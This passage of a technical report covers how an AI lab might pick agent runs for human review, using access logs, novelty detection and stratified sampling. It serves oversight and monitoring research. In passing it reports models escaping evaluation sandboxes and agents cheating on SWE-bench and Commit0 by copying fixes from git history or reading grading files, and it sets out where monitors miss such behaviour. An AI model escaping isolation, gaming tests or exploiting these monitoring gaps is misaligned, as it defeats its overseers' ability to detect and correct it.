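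Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, monitor network activity throughout, and have the model under test probe the sandbox for weaknesses, under close human supervision and without internet access. AISI similarly used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform.

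Probing can show that isolation has failed, but it gives only a lower bound on possible access because the model may miss a way out. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, so checking the settings alone would not have been enough.

If all 17 problem runs in the invented laboratory's stratum A turned out to have open network access, their expected harm would rise from 17 units to 850. Stratum A would then account for 21% of the total expected harm instead of about half a percent, even though its recorded access had not changed.

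### How tool use is distributed by risk

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct measurements. It analysed 998,481 randomly selected tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single request from an agent to a tool, such as a command to edit a file. Claude scored the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores across groups of similar calls.

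Most calls were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Risk and autonomy scores often diverged. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. This supports scoring an agent's autonomy separately from the harm it could do.

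These figures may make agents look safer than they are. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. The published groups leave out activities with too few calls or customers, which could include rare and dangerous ones. On the other hand, many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and the researchers could not tell whether actions such as financial trades were real.

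The share of calls that are irreversible is also a poor guide to the share of runs that contain one. If a run makes 200 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, there is an 80% chance that at least one will be. But such calls probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the share of runs containing one lower than 80%. A laboratory would have to count its own runs to find the actual share.

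Stein collected 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify them. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65%. The share that went to general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50%.

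This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because editing a file is an action but people can usually undo it. The two studies also measure different things, since Stein counted installations and could not see whether agents used the tools. He had download data for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers (programs that package tools for agents), and he counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. Fourteen experts agreed with Claude on 81% of labels classifying tools as action, reasoning or perception. A smaller group agreed with it on 72% of labels for whether a tool was general-purpose.

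Neither study covers experiments inside a frontier laboratory, so neither shows how many runs would fall at each level of the scale, but both can inform its design. Because so many tools now count as action tools, a simple split between reading and acting would put a large share of runs in the same group. Stein calls for a finer classification and suggests duration and reversibility as criteria.

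### Permissions that put every run at a high level

An access scale stops being useful when nearly every run is at the same level. This can easily happen if a laboratory gives all its agents shared credentials or a general-purpose tool. According to IMDA, an agent that controls a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them.

Suppose the invented laboratory gave all 20,000 runs the access that only the 1,000 runs in strata C and D need. All runs would then rank equally by granted access, so the 200 reviews would be a simple random sample, which finds 0.89 problem runs a week. If the other 19,000 runs never used their extra access, ranking by the access each run used would still pick out the 1,000.

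That works only after the runs have finished. The better long-term fix is to give each run only the access its task requires, which limits harm and makes the level of access informative again. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the factors that can contribute to incidents. Anthropic's security work in 2026 included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. With a default block, each exception leaves a record that the laboratory can use as a signal.

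### Chains of harmless tools

Several low-risk actions can add up to a dangerous one. For example, one run might read confidential data and write a summary to shared storage, and another, with outside network access, might send the contents of that storage to a contractor. Each run may look routine to a reviewer, but together they leak confidential data. Anthropic's study of tool calls would miss such combinations, because the researchers could not reconstruct longer sequences and had to judge each call in isolation.

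The laboratory can use storage logs to link each run to later runs that read its files, then score the linked runs together. For example, a run that reads confidential data and a linked run that sends traffic outside the company would score together as confidential data leaving the company. The laboratory cannot check every combination of tools by hand, since even 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A short list of dangerous combinations is more practical, such as confidential data plus outside traffic, or internal credentials plus the ability to start agents.

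Linking runs creates a problem similar to that of broad permissions. If thousands of runs read the same code library, following every file would join them all into one chain with a high score. The laboratory could follow links only within a campaign, or only through files that few runs use. Either limit would miss some chains, especially when an agent spreads its work across campaigns.

### Labels copied from templates

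People and agents often start new runs by copying the settings of old ones, including the label that describes their access. If someone adds a network tool to a template but leaves the label as "isolated", every later run made from that template will be mislabeled. If a campaign has 400 such runs, their agreement is no evidence that the label is right, because they all copied it from the same template. The prompts in Anthropic's evaluations similarly repeated a false statement about the environment. Anthropic now advises evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about what the model can reach.

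A better instruction may change how the agent behaves, but it won't correct the access level. To correct it, the laboratory should derive the level from network and identity logs and use the label only for comparison. If the firewall recorded outside traffic, the run belongs at level 4 or above, whatever its label or the agent's description. The laboratory can also test each environment before use. One test can cover all runs that share an identical environment, but if a setting changes, the laboratory should run a new test.

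As with compute records, the logs should be on a system that no run can write to. They also need enough detail to identify the run responsible for each action. If hundreds of runs share one account, an identity log shows only that the account signed in to a service. Giving each run its own temporary identity solves this.

When a partner runs the environment, as in Anthropic's incidents, the laboratory may not have the logs. It should ask for them as a condition of the work. If logs are missing, the laboratory should rank the run by the most access the run could plausibly have had, because treating a missing log as a sign of no network activity would put the run at level 1.

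## Unfamiliar methods as a signal

The invented week assumes that problem runs are far more common in stratum D, where runs use unfamiliar methods, than in stratum C, where runs have the same access but use familiar ones. To form a stratum like D, a laboratory needs a way to measure how unfamiliar a method is and some reason to think that unfamiliarity predicts problems.

### Why unfamiliar runs might need more review

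Automated checks are likely to work worst on methods their writers did not anticipate. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix known software bugs. Some agents ran `git log`, which lists a project's past changes, found the official fix there and copied it. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

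Human reviewers may have the same difficulty. Someone who has read hundreds of fine-tuning runs knows what a normal one looks like, but wouldn't know what to expect from a method they have never seen.

If automated checks are weaker on unfamiliar methods, runs that use those methods deserve more human review even if they break rules no more often than other runs. Suppose 1% of runs in each group have a problem, and automated checks catch 90% of the problem runs that use familiar methods but only 50% of those that use unfamiliar ones. Human review would then find a problem the checks missed in 0.1% of familiar runs and 0.5% of unfamiliar runs. This difference shrinks if reviewers are also worse at recognising problems in unfamiliar work.

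The stronger claim, that unfamiliar runs break rules more often, is still an assumption. No published study appears to have compared the rates for familiar and unfamiliar runs inside a laboratory. There is also evidence that many problems involve familiar actions. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that records what agents do on a computer. It found that, of the runs that passed all their tests, 7% had read the grading files and 18% contained activity unrelated to the task. Reading a file and running `git log` are ordinary actions, and they were a problem here because of their purpose.

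### How to measure unfamiliarity

Most measures start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A laboratory can embed a run's plan, code or action log. The plan is available before the run starts, but may leave things out if the agent wrote it. The log is more informative but comes later, and it may contain only what the agent reported about itself. *AgentSpy* avoids this by recording network traffic and the requests that programs make to the operating system. It then summarises each run by the commands, files and outside computers involved. These summaries distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons.

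The simplest measure is the distance to earlier runs. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) defines the nearest-neighbour score as the distance to the *k*-th nearest item, with *k* chosen by the analyst. In the following example, *k* is 3 and each run's embedding has only two numbers, though real embeddings often have thousands. New run X is at (2, 3) and new run Y is at (5, 6).

| Earlier run | Position | Distance to X | Distance to Y |
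|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | (8, 2) | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The three smallest distances to X are 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, so X scores 2.0. For Y they are 5.0, 5.0 and 5.7, so Y scores 5.7 and counts as the less familiar run. Because the score uses the third neighbour instead of the first, a single odd earlier run can't make a similar new run look normal.

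Density measures show how crowded a region is. The laboratory can count the runs near each point, or group all runs into clusters and flag the small ones. Clustering can catch unusual methods that the nearest-neighbour score misses. If ten runs use the same odd method, each has at least three close neighbours and gets a low score, but a cluster of ten still stands out beside clusters of thousands.

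An *isolation forest* scores a run by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest. The algorithm picks one of the numbers in the embedding, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats until the run is alone. It does this many times and averages the number of cuts. A lower average means a more unusual run. In the example, a random cut on the first coordinate falls between 1 and 8. Six times out of seven it falls between 2 and 8 and isolates run 5 immediately. Runs 1 to 4 are close together, so they take more cuts to separate.

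The last option is to ask a language model for a rating. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, METR and other organisations, suggests having the model sort transcripts into categories that include "other" and explain each use of "other". A laboratory could supply its own list of known methods and treat "other" as the unfamiliar group. Reviewers would then have an explanation to check, which a distance of 5.7 doesn't give them. Without such a list, the model would judge what is unusual in general, which may differ from what is unusual at that laboratory.

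### Tests on images and text

Generative models, which learn how probable different data are, can assign a higher probability to unfamiliar data than to the kind they were trained on. Early work on novelty detection often relied on these models, and it seemed reasonable to expect that they would give unfamiliar data a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new photographs from the same collection and on pictures of house numbers. The photographs scored 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means that the model assigns the data a higher probability. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way.

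The effect did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. The researchers traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. By analogy, a language model might assign high probability to a repetitive log even if the laboratory had never run a similar experiment, so low probability alone is a risky measure of novelty.

That finding is eight years old, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that generative models still have fundamental limits for this purpose. They mainly criticise a different approach, which looks for novelty in the internal features of image classifiers. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats. When they then showed it dogs, a distance-based detector ranked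 a random dog as more foreign than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing gives 50%.

A general-purpose text embedding is trained on a much wider range of material, so this failure may matter less for logs. Li and colleagues also report a more worrying result. Keeping only the features most useful for spotting one kind of foreign image improved detection of that kind by more than 10 percentage points on average, but made detection of other kinds worse. A laboratory would have to choose features without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

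Results on ordinary text are mixed. Xiao and Fan found that detection quality depends largely on the embedding, and that deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance, so a laboratory can start with a simple method. However, *TAD-Bench* (2025) shows that scores can vary widely between datasets. With one embedding, nearest-neighbour scores on six datasets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, and isolation-forest scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.89. A laboratory can't know in advance which of those datasets its logs would resemble.

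### Tests on agent logs

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested several detectors on agents' plans for everyday tasks, such as changing a telephone contract. GPT-5 inserted one to three steps that didn't belong, for example closing a music app in the middle of a request for music. The results below use the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of altered plans the detector finds.

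| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---:|
| Isolation forest | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 |
| Advani's purpose-built network | 0.92 |
| Four language models as judges | 0.81–0.95 |

The test set had 836 altered plans and 1,000 normal ones, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.63, higher than the isolation forest did. Advani attributes the poor results of the first three detectors to averaging, because they received only the mean of each plan's step embeddings. In a run of 200 steps, one strange step moves the mean by only a two-hundredth of its distance from the other steps' mean. A laboratory that uses distance or isolation scores should therefore apply them to individual actions or short stretches of a run, and keep the highest score.

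The judges' strong results may not carry over to long experiments, where a subtle problem is probably much harder to spot than a step that GPT-5 inserted into a short, routine plan. Even the purpose-built network's score fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of 11 or more. *TrajAD* (2026), which also created its faulty examples by altering good ones, reports that general-purpose language models struggled to tell the two apart. Together, the two results suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the type of anomaly, so a laboratory would need to test a judge on its own logs.

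Zhong and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because they searched real agent logs for real cheating. Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for behaviour that is common in one group of runs and rare in the others:

1. Split each run into individual actions, such as a command or a file edit.
2. Have a language model summarise each action and its apparent purpose, leaving out details of the particular project.
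3. Embed the summaries and place them on a two-dimensional map.
4. Estimate how densely each group occupies each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Show reviewers actions from the regions where the difference is largest, spreading the selections out so that they don't all come from one spot.

The researchers tested this on three sets of logs with more than 63,000 actions in total. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the tool revealed a previously unreported loophole that let agents recover the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers closed it, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The other two sets contained already known cheating. The table gives the average number of actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case.

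| Selection method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| HDBSCAN, a clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Distance from actions already selected | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Selecting actions only for being far apart was worse than selecting them at random. That measure differs from the nearest-neighbour score, but the result is still a reason not to focus on isolated points. In the SWE-bench logs, 79 of 4,006 actions cheated by using `git log`, and they formed a visible cluster that other models' logs lacked, rather than being scattered. HDBSCAN did poorly on this set even though the researchers chose its settings knowing the answers. It could identify actions that didn't fit the other groups, but could not tell one-off oddities from a concentrated pattern.

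These numbers overstate what a laboratory could expect. The researchers counted only actions within the group that contained the cheating, but a laboratory wouldn't know which group that was. If it compared 20 campaigns and read the first four actions from each, it would read 80 actions, which is still very little work. The method also depends on a pattern, which is a more serious limit. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that many of the differences the tool finds will be legitimate.

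### Difficulties in a research laboratory

Researchers are supposed to try new things, so a novelty signal will fire often. The best judge in Advani's test found 98% of altered plans, and its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of normal ones. At those rates, the invented week would produce about 1,300 flags, of which 87 would be problem runs. A flagged run would be about 15 times as likely to be a problem run as an average one, but there would be more than six times as many flags as reviews. This estimate assumes that problem runs look unusual and that experiments are as regular as telephone contracts, and neither is likely. Flagging only the most unusual 1% would keep the workload at 200 runs a week, but reviewers would get those 200 flags whether or not anything had changed. Novelty is more useful when combined with another signal, such as access in stratum D.

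Whether a run looks unfamiliar also depends on which runs it is compared with. If the laboratory compares each run with all earlier ones, a new method stops looking new within days, whereas if it uses a fixed set from January, nearly all runs may look unfamiliar by the autumn. Switching to a new agent model could also change the style of every log at once, even if the experiments stayed the same. A laboratory could keep both a recent and a fixed baseline. A run that is far from both is new, while one that is far only from the fixed set is part of a trend, and someone should examine the runs in that trend once, as a group.

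A worse problem with recent baselines is that repetition makes a bad practice look familiar. Suppose run Y in the earlier example used a forbidden shortcut and nobody reviewed it. Two more runs use the same shortcut, and then a fourth does, at a distance of less than 1 from each of the other three. The fourth run's third-nearest neighbour is less than 1 away, so the run looks more familiar than the harmless run X did. In a campaign of 400 such runs, only the first three would stand out.

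Excluding a run's own campaign from the comparison would prevent this within one campaign, but not when a practice spreads between campaigns. A stricter rule would count a run as familiar only if it resembles runs that reviewers have cleared. But that set would grow slowly at 200 reviews a week, and one mistaken clearance would make every later copy look safe. Zhong and colleagues note that their signal, which compares groups, weakens when a misbehaviour is equally common in all of them. This could easily happen if every campaign uses the same agent model. Reviewers would then have to find the practice through other signals or the random floor.

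Finally, an embedding may capture the topic of a run instead of its method. The laboratory's first experiment on protein data may land far from all other runs even if its training code is standard, while a language-model experiment that reads its own test answers may land among ordinary ones. When Zhong and colleagues removed the summaries and embedded the raw text of each action, the first confirmed case on SWE-bench moved from third place to 31st. They suggest that vocabulary specific to a task or tool could dominate the embedding.

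However, summaries can hide signs of an exploit. The instructions require the language model to leave out file paths and other details, and a path may be the only sign that the file an agent opened contained the answers. The model may also describe an exploit in harmless terms, as the judge did with `git log`. Keeping a separate record of the files and network addresses each run touched would preserve that evidence.

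Comparing runs on the same task avoids much of the confusion, and it doesn't always require an embedding. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may have found a shortcut. The Commit0 results support this, since MiniMax-M2.5 took 376 seconds with the loophole open and 1,404 seconds after the maintainers closed it.

### Estimating the share of unseen methods

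Novelty scores rank the runs on the list, but a laboratory may also want to know how much of its work uses methods that no reviewer has yet seen. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, answers this from a simple random sample:

estimated share of runs of unseen kinds = kinds that appear exactly once / runs in the sample

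If reviewers read 200 randomly drawn runs and 12 kinds of method appear exactly once, the estimated share of runs using kinds of method they have not seen is 12/200, or 6%. In a week of 20,000 runs, that would be about 1,200 runs.

This works because the next run drawn from the list is in almost the same position as a run picked at random from the 200. The picked run has a 6% chance of being one of the 12, and only then is its kind missing from the other 199.

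*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software testing, where a tester runs a program on generated inputs and must decide whether to continue. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal new behaviour fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. A laboratory could similarly track its own estimate. A rise would suggest that new methods are appearing faster than reviewers are encountering them.

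With only 200 reviews, the figure is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 divided by the sample size, which gives a typical error of up to 5.5 percentage points. The error will often be smaller, but a change from 6% to 8% in one week could easily be chance. Pooling four weeks of reviews would halve the 5.5-point maximum if the mix of methods stayed the same.

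The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If reviewers treated every run as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. If one run can use several methods, a single odd run can distort the count. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses this by counting the runs that contain at least one method seen only once. If eight of the 12 methods came from the same run and the other four from separate runs, the count would be five and the estimate 2.5%. Neither version estimates how many of the unseen runs are problem runs.

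The simple formula fails on a risk-weighted sample because the runs do not have equal chances of selection. Suppose the laboratory samples only strata A and D, drawing 100 runs at random from each. If ten of the 12 single appearances are in D and two are in A, applying the formula to each stratum gives 10% of D's 200 runs and 2% of A's 17,000. That is 360 runs, or about 2% of the two strata together. If ten are in A and two are in D, the total is 1,704 runs, or about 10%. Applying the formula to the pooled sample gives 6% in both cases.

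The error can also change over time if the results of earlier reviews influence later selection. Software testers have a similar problem with tools that choose each new input based on what earlier inputs found. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for such tools, because the chance of discovering a given error rises as the tool adapts. A tester who trusted these estimators might stop far too early. A laboratory that updates its risk model from reviews should therefore calculate the Good-Turing estimate only from runs it drew with equal probability, even if that makes the sample much smaller.

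## Forming strata and dividing the reviews among them

Runs rank differently on compute, access and unfamiliarity, and a laboratory has to turn these three rankings into strata before it can allocate its reviews. With only 200 reviews a week, it can't have many strata. Three bands of compute, six levels of access and three bands of unfamiliarity would make 54, with fewer than four reviews each on average.

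Surveys with bigger samples can divide the population more finely. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa (2018), in *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, sorted 102,172 French manufacturers into 88 strata for a sample of 1,000. The US Census Bureau's Service Annual Survey has 391 strata, according to *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*. But firms in a business survey usually report different turnovers, while most reviews of runs give the same answer, "no problem". A handful of reviews therefore provides very little information about a stratum where problems are rare.

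### Cross-classifying the signals

A laboratory can start by splitting each of the three signals into two levels and taking every combination of levels, which gives eight cells. The counts in the table are invented, and the letters show which cells merge into each of the four strata of the hypothetical week.

| Access | Method | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No network or credentials | Familiar | 17,000 (A) | 1,700 (B) |
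| No network or credentials | Unfamiliar | 260 (B) | 40 (B) |
| Network or credentials | Familiar | 650 (C) | 150 (C) |
| Network or credentials | Unfamiliar | 170 (D) | 30 (D) |

Cross-classifying the runs exposes gaps in the stratum definitions. The original labels did not cover the 260 isolated, low-compute runs with an unfamiliar method, and a run without a stratum can't be sampled. Here those 260 runs go in stratum B, which now covers isolated runs with high compute, an unfamiliar method or both.

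Some cells have too few runs to be their own stratum. The cell with 30 runs would get less than one review if the laboratory divided its reviews in proportion to size. An unbiased estimate of the sampling error requires at least two sampled items per stratum, as Wright (2016) notes in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*. The laboratory should merge a small cell with one that probably has a similar share of problem runs. If it put the 30 runs in stratum A instead, they would have the same low chance of review as 17,000 routine runs.

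*Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) describes forming strata by dividing businesses first by region and industry, then by size. A laboratory could similarly divide runs first by access, since access levels are categories, and then by compute and unfamiliarity, which are numerical.

Reviewers will sometimes discover that a run was in the wrong stratum, for instance because a run labeled "isolated" had network access. For one-time surveys, Hidiroglou advises reporting the item under its correct class but keeping its original weight in the estimates, because the weight has to reflect the run's actual chance of selection.

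### Setting the boundaries

For a numerical signal, the laboratory has to decide where "low" ends and "high" begins. Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges proposed a simple rule in 1959:

1. Divide the range of the score into narrow classes of equal width and count the runs in each.
2. Take the square root of each count.
3. Keep a running total of the square roots.
4. Divide the final total by the number of strata wanted, and place the boundaries where the running total comes closest to each multiple of the result.

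The table applies the rule to invented unfamiliarity scores.

| Score | Runs | Square root | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–1 | 6,400 | 80 | 80 |
| 1–2 | 8,100 | 90 | 170 |
| 2–3 | 2,500 | 50 | 220 |
| 3–4 | 1,600 | 40 | 260 |
| 4–5 | 900 | 30 | 290 |
| 5–6 | 400 | 20 | 310 |
| 6–7 | 100 | 10 | 320 |

For two strata, the target is half of 320, or 160. The closest running total is 170, so the boundary is a score of 2, with 14,500 runs below it and 5,500 above. For three strata, the targets are about 107 and 213, and the boundaries are scores of 1 and 3.

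The Dalenius-Hodges rule groups runs with similar scores, which works well when the quantity of interest rises steadily with the score, as a company's sales tend to rise with its payroll. Problem runs may instead be rare at every score except the highest. The cross-classification above puts the boundary at 5, so only 500 runs count as unfamiliar. If the problems are mostly among those 500, a boundary at 2 would mix them with 5,000 ordinary runs. The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for a laboratory with no review results, but the laboratory should revise the boundaries once it knows where the problem rate changes.

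Statistics Canada's method searches for the boundaries that give the most precise estimate. It often includes a "take-all" stratum of very large businesses, all of which enter the sample. In a simulation of car dealers in Alberta, Hidiroglou needed 378 businesses to reach the target precision with a take-all stratum and one sampled stratum. He needed 167 with a take-all stratum and two sampled strata, and 191 with two sampled strata and no take-all stratum.

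A survey of total sales might put huge companies in a take-all stratum because missing one can throw off the estimate. That reason doesn't apply to a count of problem runs, since each adds exactly one, however much compute it used. A laboratory would instead review every run in a group because a problem there could cause great harm.

### Adding scores or letting one signal decide

Instead of cross-classifying, a laboratory could score each signal from 1 to 10 and add the scores. A 5-hour run that uses a familiar method and holds administrator credentials would score 1 for compute, 10 for access and 1 for unfamiliarity, a total of 12. An ordinary tuning run with scores of 5, 4 and 4 would total 13 and rank higher. Adding the scores lets low compute offset powerful credentials, even though a 5-hour run can misuse a password as badly as a 5,000-hour run.

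Tripling the weight on access would reverse the order of these two runs, with totals of 32 and 21. But a cheap run with little access and a completely unfamiliar method would then total only 14. With any weights, a run with one alarming score can rank below a run that is average in every respect.

The alternative is to rank each run by its highest score. The run with administrator credentials then scores 10 and the tuning run 5. The drawback is that many runs will rank high. If each signal marks 5% of runs as high and the signals are independent, about 14% of runs, or roughly 2,850 a week, will be high on at least one. An unreliable signal could fill much of that group by itself. The highest score also can't distinguish a run with powerful credentials from one that has the same credentials and an unfamiliar method. In the hypothetical week, the first has a 4% chance of a problem and the second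 has a 15% chance.

The four strata avoid both weaknesses. One high signal is enough to keep a run out of stratum A, so the low-compute run with credentials goes to C, as it would with any amount of compute. An unfamiliar method would move it to D.

### Neyman allocation

After forming the strata, the laboratory has to divide its 200 reviews among them. *Neyman allocation* is the division that gives the most precise estimate for all runs together. Jerzy Neyman published it in 1934, but according to *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (Kadane, 2005), a paper by Gram had anticipated it in 1883.

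Let stratum *h* contain N_h runs, of which reviewers read n_h, and let S_h be the standard deviation of the findings in that stratum, a measure of how much they vary from run to run. The variance of the estimated total, which is the average squared error caused by the luck of the draw, is

V = Σ N_h²S_h² / n_h − Σ N_hS_h²

Only the first sum depends on how the laboratory divides its reviews. Kadane finds the minimum with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to minimise a quantity while holding another fixed. Here the fixed quantity is the total number of reviews, *n*. At the minimum, the following ratio has the same value, λ, in every stratum:

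N_h²S_h² / n_h² = λ

The ratio is approximately the amount by which one more review in stratum *h* would reduce the variance. If it were higher in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first would improve the estimate. Solving for n_h shows that it is proportional to N_hS_h, and making the sample sizes add up to *n* gives

n_h = n × N_hS_h / Σ N_iS_i

For a yes-or-no finding, each problem run counts as 1 and every other run as 0. If p_h is the share of problem runs in the stratum, then

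S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h))

This is zero if no run has a problem or if all do, and highest when half do.

| Stratum | N_h | p_h | S_h | N_hS_h | Reviews | Expected finds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: isolated, familiar, cheap | 17,000 | 0.1% | 0.032 | 537 | 118 | 0.12 |
| B: isolated, high compute or unfamiliar | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 141 | 31 | 0.16 |
| C: network or credential access | 800 | 4% | 0.196 | 157 | 35 | 1.40 |
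| D: such access plus an unfamiliar method | 200 | 15% | 0.357 | 71 | 16 | 2.40 |
| All runs | 20,000 | 0.445% | | 907 | 200 | 4.07 |

Reviewers would find about 4.1 problem runs a week, compared with 0.89 in a simple random sample, and the variance of the estimated total would be about 54% lower. A simple random sample would need around 430 reviews to be as precise. Most of the gain in precision comes from the unequal sampling rates, since dividing the reviews among the same strata in proportion to their size would lower the variance by only 6%.

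Even so, the standard error, or the typical size of the error, falls only from 94 problem runs to 63, and the true number is 89. One week still provides too few reviews for a reliable count. Pooling four weeks would bring the standard error of the weekly average down to about 32.

More than half of the reviews go to stratum A, where reviewers would find a problematic run about once every eight weeks. Each reviewed run there represents 144 others, so a small error in A's rate has a large effect on the total.

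The formula can also help the laboratory decide whether to separate two strata. Separating C from D helps more with finding problem runs than with estimating their number. If the laboratory merged the two, the variance would rise by only about 3%, because they hold just 5% of the runs. But expected finds would fall from 4.1 to 3.5, because runs in D would no longer be reviewed at a higher rate than those in C.

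### Weighting by severity

Neyman allocation is designed to make estimates precise and doesn't account for harm, so a run that leaks credentials counts the same as one that breaks a minor logging rule. If the laboratory cares more about one than the other, it has to specify their relative weights.

Suppose it decides that a problem run in C or D is ten times as serious as one in A or B. Each problem run in C or D then counts as 10 instead of 1, which multiplies S_h by ten in those strata. The same formula now gives 36 reviews to A, 10 to B, 106 to C and 48 to D, and expected finds rise to about 11.5.

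The table compares the options. The weighted total counts each problem run once, or ten times if it is in C or D, and its true value is 647.

| Division of 200 reviews | A | B | C | D | Expected finds | Standard error of the count (true value 89) | Standard error of the weighted total (true value 647) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample, on average | 170 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0.9 | 94 | 784 |
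| Neyman | 118 | 31 | 35 | 16 | 4.1 | 63 | 315 |
| Neyman with severity weights | 36 | 10 | 106 | 48 | 11.5 | 101 | 195 |
| Everything in D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 30 | no estimate | no estimate |

Severity weights make the estimate of total harm much more precise, but they make the estimated number of problem runs less precise than a simple random sample would. Stratum A has only 36 reviews, so each problem found there adds 472 runs to that estimate. Publishing a prevalence figure and limiting harm therefore call for different samples.

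Severity weighting is still meant for estimation, but it estimates total harm instead of a count. If the only aim were to catch as much harm as possible this week, it would still be best to send every review to stratum D. The weighted division keeps some reviews in A and B because harm there is part of the total.

The allocation depends heavily on the chosen weights. With the harm figures from the access example (1 for a problem run in A, 2 in B and 50 in C or D), the formula gives 9 reviews to A, 5 to B, 128 to C and 58 to D. People have to set the weights, because no sample can show whether a leaked credential is ten or fifty times as bad as a logging violation. They should do so before the draw, when they can't yet see which weights would produce a convenient result.

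Official statistics has a precedent for such weights. Hidiroglou uses a 1988 method by M. D. Bankier that assigns each stratum an importance, such as its total sales. If a laboratory sets each stratum's importance to its total expected harm and gives that importance full effect, the method produces the severity-weighted division above.

Bankier's method can also give every stratum an estimate with about the same relative precision, which matters to a statistical agency that publishes figures for each province. A laboratory should be careful about copying this, because low rates are the hardest to estimate in relative terms. Equal relative precision would take 119 reviews in A, 53 in B, 19 in C and only 9 in D.

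### When some reviews take longer

Reviews of runs with network access may take longer, because someone has to check where the traffic went. If c_h is the cost of a review in stratum *h*, Kadane shows that the best division becomes

n_h proportional to N_hS_h / √c_h

Suppose a review takes one hour in A and B but four hours in C and D. The earlier division of 118, 31, 35 and 16 reviews would then take 353 hours. For the same total time, the new formula gives about 167, 44, 24 and 11 reviews, which reduces the variance by about 11%. It also reduces expected finds from 4.1 to 3.0, because it assigns fewer reviews to C and D, where each one takes longer. If the laboratory also uses severity weights, it should multiply S_h by them before dividing by the square root of the review time.

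The square root is easy to omit. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* divides by the time per review itself, which in this example would give about 209, 55, 15 and 7 reviews. That is as bad as ignoring review time altogether, because both mistakes, apart from rounding, make the first part of the variance equal to (Σ N_hS_h) × (Σ N_hS_hc_h) / C, where C is the total time available. Dividing by the full time per review goes too far because each extra review in a stratum with quick reviews adds less information than the one before.

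### Unknown problem rates

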